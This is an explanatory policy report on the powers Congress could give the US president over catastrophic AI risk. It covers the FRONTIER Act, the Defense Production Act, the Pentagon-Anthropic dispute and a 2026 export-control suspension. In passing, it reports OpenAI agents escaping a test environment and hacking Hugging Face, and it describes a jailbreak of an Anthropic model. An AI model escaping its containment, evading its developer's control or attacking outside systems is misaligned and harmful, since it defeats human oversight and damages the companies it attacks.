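# What powers Congress could give the US president to assess and prepare for catastrophic AI risks

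## Why the president needs a statute to act on frontier AI

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. A few companies build such models, and the heads of several have warned that later versions could cause harm on a very large scale. Since 2023 the executive branch of the US government has responded to that danger mostly with voluntary agreements, executive orders and statutes that Congress wrote for other purposes. No act of Congress yet gives a federal official a general power to make developers submit models for testing, or to suspend a model because it has become too dangerous. Several bills would create such powers. The one with the longest history is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Reps. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July 2026.

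### Where presidential power comes from

Some of the president's power comes directly from the Constitution. Article II makes him commander in chief, gives him a leading role in foreign affairs and requires him to see that the laws are carried out. But Article I gives the power to regulate business to Congress.

Most of what a president can do to a private company therefore rests on statutory authority, which is power granted by an act of Congress. Some statutes grant powers that the president can use at any time. The Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950, for instance, lets him prioritize contracts, expand supply and gather industrial information for national defense. Other statutes grant powers that he can use only after declaring an emergency. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat may regulate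 transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Congress often gives a power to a cabinet secretary instead of the president. The president can usually still direct how the secretary uses it, because he appoints her and can dismiss her.

*Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, which the Supreme Court decided in June 1952, concerned a president who acted without a statute. The United States was fighting in Korea, and the steelworkers' union had called a strike for April 9. The night before, President Truman ordered his secretary of commerce, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Truman cited no statute that authorized the seizure, relying instead on the emergency and his general powers as president and commander in chief. The companies sued, and the Court ruled against Truman 6–3. Justice Black, writing for the Court, held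 that the order amounted to lawmaking, which the Constitution leaves to Congress.

Lawyers remember the case mainly for a concurring opinion by Justice Jackson, who sorted presidential actions by their relation to what Congress has done. When a president acts with authorization from Congress, his power is greatest, because he adds the delegated power to his own. When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, he acts in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", where the outcome is likely to depend on events and how Congress has behaved. When he acts against the will of Congress, his power is at its "lowest ebb", and he can win only if the Constitution gives him a power that Congress may not restrict. Jackson put the steel seizure in this last category. Congress had already passed three statutes on seizures and labor disputes, each with its own procedure, and Truman had followed none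 of them. Five years earlier, Congress had also considered and rejected letting the government seize plants to stop strikes.

The three dissenters thought this far too narrow. Chief Justice Vinson argued that Truman had only kept steel flowing to an army at war until Congress could decide what to do, and had reported to Congress at once. People who favor a strong executive still make a version of that argument, saying that a president may have to act in an emergency before Congress can vote. Jackson answered that he suspected the framers feared that "emergency powers would tend to kindle emergencies," a line critics of wide emergency powers still quote.

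Suppose government testers concluded that a new model in a California data center could guide a terrorist group through making a pathogen. A presidential order to disconnect the model would resemble Truman's order to Sawyer to seize the steel mills, because it would be urgent, tied to national security, and aimed at private property inside the country. The president's lawyers would search older statutes for one that might authorize the order, and a court would have to decide whether it did. If they found none, the president would at best be in Justice Jackson's "zone of twilight," where his authority is uncertain.

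A statute can strengthen or weaken the president's authority to act. The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary of commerce suspend a model through a binding, time-limited emergency order, and an order that followed the bill's terms would fall into Jackson's strongest category. But according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the same provision would be the only means by which any federal actor could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A president who bypassed it to restrict a model on that ground would, like Truman, be acting against the will of Congress.

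### What an executive order can and cannot do

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. Officials obey it because the president is their superior. Private developers don't work under the president, so an order can bind them only where a statute (or, rarely, the Constitution) lets the president impose the duty. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required some developers to report to the government, and it relied on the Defense Production Act (DPA) for that requirement.

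Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on December 11, 2025, illustrates the limits of acting without a statute. Trump wanted to get rid of burdensome state AI laws. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the order told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge such laws in court, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain federal broadband funds. Both measures rely on the executive branch's own lawyers and the money it administers. The order did not strike down any state laws. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argued that no president has the authority to do that.

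An order can still put pressure on a company. The president can set terms for what agencies buy, offer access to government expertise, or simply ask for cooperation. In early June 2026 the White House issued an order requesting early access to AI models for oversight, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Requests are quick to make, and their terms can change as fast as the technology does, but they work only while the developer agrees. The next president can also cancel an order, as Trump did with Biden's on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

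### The models, the risk and the developers

Any statute has to define what it covers. The FRONTIER Act's definitions are the most fully developed federal ones so far, so they matter beyond that bill.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, defines a frontier model as a "foundation model" whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general purposes and usable in a wide range of ways. The count includes the original training run, later fine-tuning and other substantial modification, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages.

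Catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. (Trahan's office rounds these figures to "50+" and "$1B+" in its summary.) The incident must also be one in which the model does at least one of the following:

- gives help that is not publicly available in developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
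- carries out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that anyone could find in similar form elsewhere, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from software combinations in which the model did not materially contribute to the harm. It would also exclude a thousand separate frauds that together cost $1 billion, because the harm has to come from one incident, and a cyberattack whose main cost was a fall in share prices, because the bill does not count lost equity value as property damage. An emergency order requires an imminent catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as one that is "present or impending", without specifying a number of days.

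The bill then sorts developers into three tiers based on their revenue and AI spending over the preceding 36 months, including those of their corporate affiliates.

| Tier | Training compute | Gross revenue | AI development spending | Main duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | More than 10^26 operations | No threshold | No threshold | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
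| Large frontier developer | Same | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a risk framework; hire an annual auditor; register |
| Very large frontier developer | Same | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Retain a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) |

A developer moves up a tier only if it passes both financial tests. A new laboratory that had spent $15 billion but sold almost nothing would stay in the lowest tier, unless a rich affiliate's finances qualified it for a higher one. In the lowest tier, it would not have to publish a framework or undergo an audit. The emergency power, however, applies to every frontier developer, whatever its tier.

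One weakness of the compute thresholds is that a new official, the under secretary of commerce for AI security, could raise them by regulation but not lower them. Raising them would help as today's frontier models become ordinary. But if better methods let a company train an equally dangerous model with less computing power, Congress would have to amend the law to cover it.

### Four tasks that need different powers

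Talk of "regulating" frontier AI runs together four jobs, and authority for one of them does not bring authority for the others.

The government has to learn what a model can do, either by getting information from the developer or by testing the model itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does such testing, but FedScoop reported in June that Congress has never formally authorized the center.

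Someone must then judge whether the danger is great enough to act on. This judgment is partly technical and partly about how much risk the public should bear for a model's benefits. The FRONTIER Act sets different tests for routine assessments and emergency orders. In a routine assessment, an IVO, a private evaluator licensed by the government, judges whether the developer has reduced risk enough that the model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk. An emergency order requires the secretary to find an imminent catastrophic risk.

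Stopping or restricting a model is the most intrusive job, and the one where *Youngstown* limits the president most. A president who shuts down a product worth billions of dollars will end up in court, which rarely happens to one who only asks questions.

Much of the work of preparing for harm requires no power over developers. Hospitals, power grid operators and emergency agencies have to be ready for an attack that wasn't prevented, or for a model that no order can recall because copies have already spread. They usually lack enough money, plans and clarity about who is in charge. As summarized by Trahan's office, none of the FRONTIER Act's nine sections deals with this work.

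### From voluntary testing to the FRONTIER Act

In July 2023 seven companies promised the Biden White House to let outsiders test their models before release. Biden issued an executive order on AI that October, and the Commerce Department then set up the US AI Safety Institute. In August 2024 the institute signed voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. After Trump revoked the order, his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, kept the institute and in June 2025 renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

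For most of the next year, the fight in Washington was over preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1, 2025 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Trump's December order and a White House legislative framework of March 20, 2026 sought preemption by other means. The debate shifted that spring because of concern about Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model skilled at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The White House order on early access and the suspension of Anthropic's models both came in June. The government had to rely on older law for the suspension.

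On June 4, two days after the order on early access, Obernolte and Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) led with the preemption provision, which drew the most criticism. The draft also included research funding, workforce programs, and a formal basis for CAISI with $100 million a year for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the draft's frontier-safety sections borrowed heavily from state laws in California and New York and from a similar Illinois bill then awaiting the governor's signature, the only one of the three to require third-party audits.

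The draft would have gone to as many as eight committees as a single bill, so its drafters split it up. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that the House Science Committee approved eleven bills containing most of the package in July. The part on catastrophic risk became the FRONTIER Act. Trahan's office said in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that the sponsors spent seven weeks revising the act to narrow its preemption and sharpen its audit and reporting provisions.

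The sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, after AI agents from OpenAI had escaped a test environment and hacked another technology company, Hugging Face. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, quotes Rep. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and one of the bill's original sponsors, calling the breakout "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors." The breakout did not prompt the bill, whose June draft already included incident reporting and outside evaluation. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* lists other proposals, including a bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act from the same day; a Stop Rogue AI Act in September, whose sponsors cited the Hugging Face attack; and a plan by Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep.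 Greg Casar to ban superintelligence.

The FRONTIER Act drew objections both from people who wanted more regulation and from people who wanted less. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, complained that the bill would block state laws immediately and permanently, while the federal market in private evaluators would take years to set up. The June draft's preemption had been broader, but it would have lapsed after three years unless Congress renewed it. ARI also objected that the bill let developers decide whether to release a model that posed a serious threat. Trump was hostile to the effort. When several AI company leaders called for slower development in September, he called the idea of an AI takeover a "hoax", and Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress could not rush legislation. Later that month, Trump and six technology executives signed an accord that relies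 largely on voluntary steps such as internal and external safety audits. He has encouraged "self-policing", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

Democrats then won both chambers of Congress in the November 3 elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the new majorities at no fewer than 259 to 173 in the House and at 56 to 44 in the Senate. It also cites a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help to build their successors. An outline that Trahan released on November 19 replaces the old preemption clause with a minimum standard, so stricter state laws would remain in force. Her office had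 not released the full text ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

The redraft may lose the bill some support. The technology industry has most wanted a single national rulebook from Congress, and a federal floor leaves companies subject to state laws as well. The prospects for a presidential emergency power therefore depend partly on a largely separate dispute about federalism. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the redraft with two similar proposals from the first days of December, Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a bipartisan House draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

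In September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a December floor vote on a combined package. There is no sign of either as of December 4, 2026. A September copy of LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the July 23 referral to the Energy and Commerce and Science committees as the last action. The AI measures moving this month are restrictions on chip sales to China. Congressional leaders have agreed to attach them to the annual defense bill, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

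Unless the House and Senate both pass the bill in the next few weeks, it will die with the current Congress on January 3, 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Rep. Frank Pallone, a New Jersey Democrat, is in line to chair Energy and Commerce, according to *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* (Keith, 2026). A friendlier committee would not guarantee passage, because ending debate in the Senate normally takes 60 votes, four more than the Democrats will have. Trump could also veto the bill, and overriding him would take 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate.

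## The Defense Production Act: reports, priority orders and industry agreements

The Defense Production Act was one of the three statutes that Truman did not use in 1952. Congress had enacted it in September 1950 to mobilize industry for the Korean War, and one of its seven titles let the government condemn property needed for defense. That title and three others have lapsed. Titles I, III and VII remain, and they let a president put government orders ahead of other customers' orders, pay companies to build capacity, demand information, and protect competitors who cooperate from antitrust suits. The Biden administration used Title VII to require safety reports from AI developers, and the Trump administration threatened to use Title I to make a developer drop limits on how the military could use its model.

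Only two of the four powers that matter for AI can bind an unwilling company.

| Power | Who acts | What the official must find | What the company must do | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority and allocation orders (Title I) | The president, who has delegated the power to six agencies | The order is necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense | Accept the order and fill it first, or distribute goods as directed | For a willful violation, a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both |
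| Funding (Title III) | The president, who must make the main findings himself | The item is essential to national defense, industry won't supply it in time without help, and the aid is the most practical remedy | Nothing, unless it takes the money | None beyond the contract |
| Information gathering (section 705) | The president, who has delegated the power to the Commerce Department | The information is necessary or appropriate to administer or enforce the Act | Answer questions, keep records, allow inspections | Same as for Title I |
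| Voluntary agreements (section 708) | The president or a Senate-confirmed delegate, with the attorney general's approval | Conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs | Nothing, unless it joins | None, but a company that strays from the agreement loses its antitrust defense |

A $10,000 fine is negligible for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The prison term matters more because executives who refuse an order could serve it. The government can also ask a court for an injunction.

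### What counts as national defense

All four powers depend on the Act's definition of "national defense", which Congress has widened several times since 1950. It now covers "programs for military and energy production or construction", military aid to other countries, stockpiling, space, "homeland security" and "any directly related activity". It also includes "critical infrastructure protection and restoration". Under the Act, homeland security includes efforts to prevent terrorist attacks in the United States and reduce the country's vulnerability to them. Critical infrastructure includes computer systems whose loss would do grave damage to the economy or public health.

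Much AI safety reporting fits that language. A developer's report on whether its model could help terrorists make a pathogen concerns homeland security, and a test of whether the model can break into the software that runs a power grid concerns critical infrastructure. The armed forces and their contractors also use these models, so the government has an ordinary reason, as a buyer, to ask whether they are secure and reliable. The language fits less well when a model escapes its developer's control with no terrorist or foreign power involved, and an official would have to argue that the escape endangered infrastructure or defense production. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk expressly covers that case.

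Guidance from the interagency committee that coordinates use of the Act is even broader. Under this guidance, Title I can be used against "acts of terrorism, cyberattacks, pandemics, and catastrophic disasters," according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*.

A definition of national defense broad enough to cover AI safety reports can also cover many other things, and critics of the Act object to that breadth. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) criticizes an "ever-expanding definition of national defense" under which presidents of both parties have subsidized favored industries. Five days before the essay appeared, the Department of Energy announced up to $150 million in Title III money for oil refineries (*Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American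 Refinery*, 2026).

### Biden's reporting requirement

Section 705 lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" when he needs it to administer or enforce the Act, including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, has mostly used this power to survey one industry at a time. It last surveyed the AI sector in 1994, but it still surveys defense suppliers. In November 2026, the Pentagon and BIS announced a survey of about 500 organizations in 3D printing, according to Newsroom America.

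Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on October 30, 2023, asked for much more. It told the Commerce Department to require reports from any company that was developing, or intended to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". Until the department wrote its own technical definition, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Companies had to report on:

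- their current and planned training runs, and how they protected them from theft and tampering;
- who owned and held the model's weights, the learned numbers that anyone would need to run a copy, and how the company guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get dangerous behavior out of a model.

Owners of very large computing clusters also had to disclose the clusters' location and total computing power. The Commerce Department said it had begun requiring reports by late January 2024, though it had published no rule. At first, companies had to share results only from tests they had chosen to run, so a developer that had not checked whether its model could help with a biological weapon had no result to share.

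The department proposed a formal rule in September 2024. The rule would have required companies to notify BIS each quarter if they had carried out a training run above 10^26 operations, had acquired a computing cluster above a set size, or planned to do either within six months. BIS would then have sent questions about training, security, weights and test results, which companies would have had 30 days to answer. The bureau expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies. It justified the questions partly by arguing that the defense industry would come to depend on these models and that the government needed to know whether they were available, safe and reliable.

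Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished the rule, and the department has not finished it since. Section 705 and the 2012 executive order that delegates its authority to the department remain in place, so a future president could restore the reporting duty by signing a new order.

While the order was in force, Republican officials, libertarian commentators and some industry groups argued that it was unlawful because the Act concerns producing things, not restricting them, and because AI presented no national emergency. Both arguments are weak against a reporting duty, since reporting restricts nothing and section 705 does not require an emergency. The Institute for Law & AI calls both arguments "legally dubious".

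The institute's memo objects more strongly to how far the order departed from past practice. Earlier surveys covered an industry at a single point in time, while Biden's order required companies to keep reporting indefinitely. In 1992, President George H. W. Bush complained that even collecting industrial data in peacetime under section 705 would "intrude inappropriately" on the people who own and work in American businesses. His remark does not bind courts, and no company sued over Biden's order, so no judge has decided how far section 705 extends.

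### The Pentagon's threat to Anthropic

The Trump administration's clash with Anthropic raised a harder question, because the Pentagon wanted to change what the company supplied. Anthropic had a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million and had supplied its Claude models to defense agencies since 2024. In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare but gave up most of its other restrictions.

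Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24, 2026, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree to provide its services without its restrictions. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it. These facts come from the undisputed account in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A senior defense official quoted in Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) went further, saying the aim was to make Anthropic adapt the model itself to the Pentagon's needs, with no safeguards.

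Whether the Act allows either demand depends on which part of Title I the government uses. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, distinguishes two powers in the same sentence of the statute. The first lets the government place a priority order for a product the company already sells, which the company must fill before anyone else's order. Agencies do this routinely, including for software. The second lets the government make a company accept work it doesn't want, and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions the president deems necessary or appropriate. Officials have seldom used this second power since the Korean War, when they used it to ration copper and aluminum.

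Under the second power, the Pentagon could argue that Claude without the contract restrictions is the same model, with the same weights, and that the president may set the conditions on which a service is allocated. Anthropic could answer that the restrictions are part of the service and that it sells no unrestricted version. That answer matters because Commerce Department regulations normally let a company refuse an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who rejects its usual terms of sale, though the department can override both rules. Rozenshtein, who teaches law at the University of Minnesota, thinks the broad allocation language somewhat favors the government in this argument.

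Forced retraining would be harder to defend, since a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government could cite the Act's definition of "services", which includes developing a critical technology. But James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, has argued that Congress should have said so clearly if it wanted companies to accept contracts for things they don't ordinarily make. Rozenshtein compares forced retraining to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one such request because Congress had chosen not to grant the power. The Pentagon would have had a stronger legal basis than the FBI, because it has an express power to compel industry, while the FBI was relying on a general statute about court orders.

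An order can also have an effect even if a court later strikes it down. Refusing one is a crime, so a company would probably comply under protest while it asked a judge to intervene. Rival developers had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, which left Anthropic isolated.

Amodei refused on February 26, and the government carried out the other threat. On February 27, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could deal with Anthropic at all. The formal designations followed on March 3, under two procurement statutes. Hegseth never issued a Defense Production Act order, so no court has ruled whether Title I could have forced Anthropic to comply.

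Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts and got opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on August 27 that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and misused a statute about sabotage by adversaries. She counted the Defense Production Act threat against the government because it was hard to present Anthropic as a danger to national security days after Hegseth had proposed treating it as essential to national security. Lin's permanent injunction stands, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*.

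The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by 2 to 1 on September 25. The statute in that case covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product's design or operation, and the majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks qualifies. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" (Associated Press, *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk*, 2026), but held that the definition turned on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." The Pentagon may therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defense work, though the ruling does not bar other agencies from using it. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed that request on November 18 (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).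 Morse expects the court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

In this dispute, the developer wanted limits and the government turned to a national security statute to remove them. Most proposals for AI emergency powers assume the opposite, that the government will want more caution than the developer does.

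### Could the Act stop a dangerous model?

A president facing an imminent catastrophic risk would want a model withdrawn or kept from certain users, the reverse of what Hegseth wanted. The objection that the Act is about production is strong here, because Title I orders have nearly always required companies to make or deliver something. During the pandemic, for instance, federal agencies used priority orders to get masks and ventilators made on a government timetable.

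The reply is that rationing has always restricted people too. A manufacturer who could not get copper in 1951 had to cut back. In April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used Title I to allocate certain masks and medical gloves to domestic use, which barred private companies from exporting them without its approval. The Institute for Law & AI writes that no administration has used the allocation power since the Cold War, but the 2020 order is a more recent example.

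Both cases, though, involved scarce goods that the country needed more of. The Act even requires a finding of scarcity before the president can control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. A dangerous model is not scarce, and the government would not be conserving it for a better use. An order suspending one would be framed as rationing but would serve a purpose that rationing never has. Judges who apply the major questions doctrine, which demands clear authorization from Congress for powers of great economic importance, would find such an order easy to strike down. The production objection therefore has real force against a suspension order but little against a reporting duty.

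The Institute for Law & AI describes two less direct routes. In one, the government allocates advanced chips, which are scarce, only to developers that meet safety conditions. In the other, it orders companies that don't meet the conditions to put other work ahead of training dangerous models. The institute calls this an "unprecedentedly aggressive" use of Title I and thinks it unlikely. Even if the courts allowed it, cutting off new chips would not withdraw a model that customers were already using.

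Title I looks more useful for responding to an attack. During a crisis, the government could require cloud computing providers to fill its orders first, for example so that it could find and patch the software flaws that an AI system was exploiting. That would be an ordinary priority order for a service that companies already sell.

### Funding, and agreements between competitors

Title III authorizes loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies. In spring 2020 the Pentagon used it to award $133 million for N95 masks and $138 million for vaccine supplies, and in March 2023 Biden authorized spending on circuit boards and chip packaging. The government could support secure AI hardware in the same way, and could write reporting or security conditions into the contracts. These conditions would bind only companies that take the money, and the largest developers, which spend $10 billion or more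 on AI, could easily do without it. Title III would therefore have more influence over small suppliers of security equipment than over the developers whose models cause the most concern.

Section 708 may be the most underrated part of the Act for AI safety. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit output, so developers who jointly promised to slow down could be sued or prosecuted, whatever their motives. Section 708 gives them a defense, in civil and criminal cases, for actions they take under a government-approved agreement. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that developers could use it to share information about dangerous capabilities, do joint safety research and adopt common standards. They could also agree to pause, or to set a pace for increasing the size of training runs.

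To make such an agreement, the president or a Senate-confirmed delegate must first find that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defense or its preparedness programs. A delegate also needs the attorney general's approval before consulting companies, and the Federal Trade Commission has a role as well. Before the agreement takes effect, the sponsoring official must certify that it is necessary, and the attorney general must find that nothing less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. An agreement lasts up to five years. A company that relies on the legal defense must prove that it followed the agreement's terms.

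Trump used this power in June 2026, when a presidential memo let the Pentagon bring munitions makers together to fix supply problems during the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. The preparation took nine months, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry*. Nine months is a long time in AI development, so developers would need to have an agreement in place before an emergency.

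An agreement to slow AI development would also be harder to justify than one to make more missiles. Its defenders would have to show that delay helps "provide for the national defense", perhaps by giving infrastructure owners time to patch flaws before models that can exploit them become widespread. Opponents would say that delay weakens national defense because Chinese developers would not be parties to the agreement. They would also worry that a few rich companies could use it to hold back smaller rivals, a harm the attorney general's review is meant to catch. Any developer could refuse to join, and no agreement would take effect unless the president wanted it. Trump's reaction to the September calls for slower development suggests he does not.

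### Which parts expire, and what the renewal bill would change

Most of the Act lapses unless Congress keeps renewing it. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) identifies four exceptions. The two relevant here are section 708 itself and section 707, which protects companies from liability for obeying orders under the Act. The others are a section that limits wage and price controls and section 721, on foreign investment review. If the rest of the Act lapsed, developers could still get antitrust cover under section 708, but the government would lose its Title I orders, its Title III funding power and section 705.

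The Act lapsed after September 30, 2025, during a budget standoff. Congress did not renew it until November, and then only to January 30, 2026. A further extension carried it through September 2026, and the stopgap spending law that Trump signed in early September extended it again, according to The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump*. The new expiry date appears to be December 11, 2026, one week from now, when the government's temporary funding and many of the other programs in that law run out.

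The main proposal for a longer renewal is H.R. 7688. Rep. Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, and four cosponsors from both parties introduced it on February 25, the day after Hegseth's ultimatum. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee in June would have attached much the same text to the annual defense bill.

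The committee-reported version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) would narrow Title I in some ways. The president may now issue orders he deems "necessary or appropriate"; the bill would delete "or appropriate". Under the bill, he could control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only to address a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. These controls would end after a year, but he could extend them once, by up to 180 days, if he reported to Congress that the extension was essential. The bill would also raise the maximum fine for violating a Title I order to $100,000.

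Other provisions would have the opposite effect. They would let officials waive regulations to speed up priority purchases of critical technologies, and would put more emphasis on public health events in the definition of national defense.

The changes to Title I would matter less for AI than they seem to. The emergency requirement applies to rationing in the civilian market, so it would not have stopped Hegseth from sending Anthropic a priority order. Deleting "or appropriate" would have helped Anthropic a little, because Hegseth told the company that the government had other vendors, which makes it harder to call Anthropic's unrestricted model necessary. But the president would still decide whether it was necessary. The revised Title I also does not settle whether a company must supply a product it does not already make.

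### Amendments that would fit the Act to AI

Congress could use a renewal of the Defense Production Act to amend it. Congress has to keep renewing most of the Act whatever happens to AI legislation, and a short amendment could pass without reopening the dispute over preemption that has slowed the FRONTIER Act.

The simplest change would be to amend section 705 by adding the assessment of catastrophic risk from frontier models to the purposes for which the Commerce Department may collect information, and by stating that the department may require continuing reports. That would settle the doubts about Biden's order and cover loss of control, which the act's definition of national defense does not clearly cover. The new reporting duty would need a penalty large enough to matter to a large developer, and Congress could place the duty among the provisions that don't expire. Defenders of the present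 law could object that section 705 is already broad enough and that fixed thresholds in a statute would become outdated. Those who share Grabow's view would object that each such addition makes it easier to classify something else as national defense.

Congress needs to settle the question about Title I that the Anthropic dispute left open. It could let the government demand priority access to a model as the developer sells it, but require a separate statute before the government could compel a developer to remove safeguards or retrain the model. People who want a strong executive would prefer the opposite rule, because they think elected officials, not companies, should decide how the military uses its tools. Either rule would be clearer than the current text, which lets the government get much of what it wants by threatening an order whose legality is doubtful.

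Congress could declare that catastrophic risk from frontier models satisfies the threat finding required by section 708, and set a deadline for the attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission to review a proposed agreement. Developers could then negotiate terms in advance, including what would trigger a pause and who would verify it. Banning them from discussing prices or dividing up customers would address part of the antitrust concern.

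A power to suspend models belongs in a separate law. If Congress put it in Title I, it would come with a definition of national defense that now extends to oil refineries, a maximum fine of $10,000, and an expiry date that Congress has already failed once to extend in time.

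## Export controls and emergency economic powers: the June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models

The Defense Production Act gives a president no clear way to take a dangerous model off the market. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick instead used export control law, which governs what American companies may send abroad or share with foreigners. He ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and within hours nobody could use either one. The government had never used export controls to cut off access to an AI model.

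### From release to recall

Anthropic had held Mythos back from wide release because of its hacking abilities. Fable 5 was the public version, with extra guardrails meant to block hacking. Anthropic gave officials a preview soon after the June 2 White House order created a voluntary framework for early access, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release (The Straits Times, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). Fable 5 went on sale on June 9.

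The suspension stemmed from a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's guardrails. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) identified Amazon as the "trusted partner" that told the government it had found one. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

Accounts of the jailbreak's severity differed. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said it turned Fable into something close to a working cyberweapon. He said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws (MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models*). The company said the flaws found this way were minor and that other public models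 could find them too.

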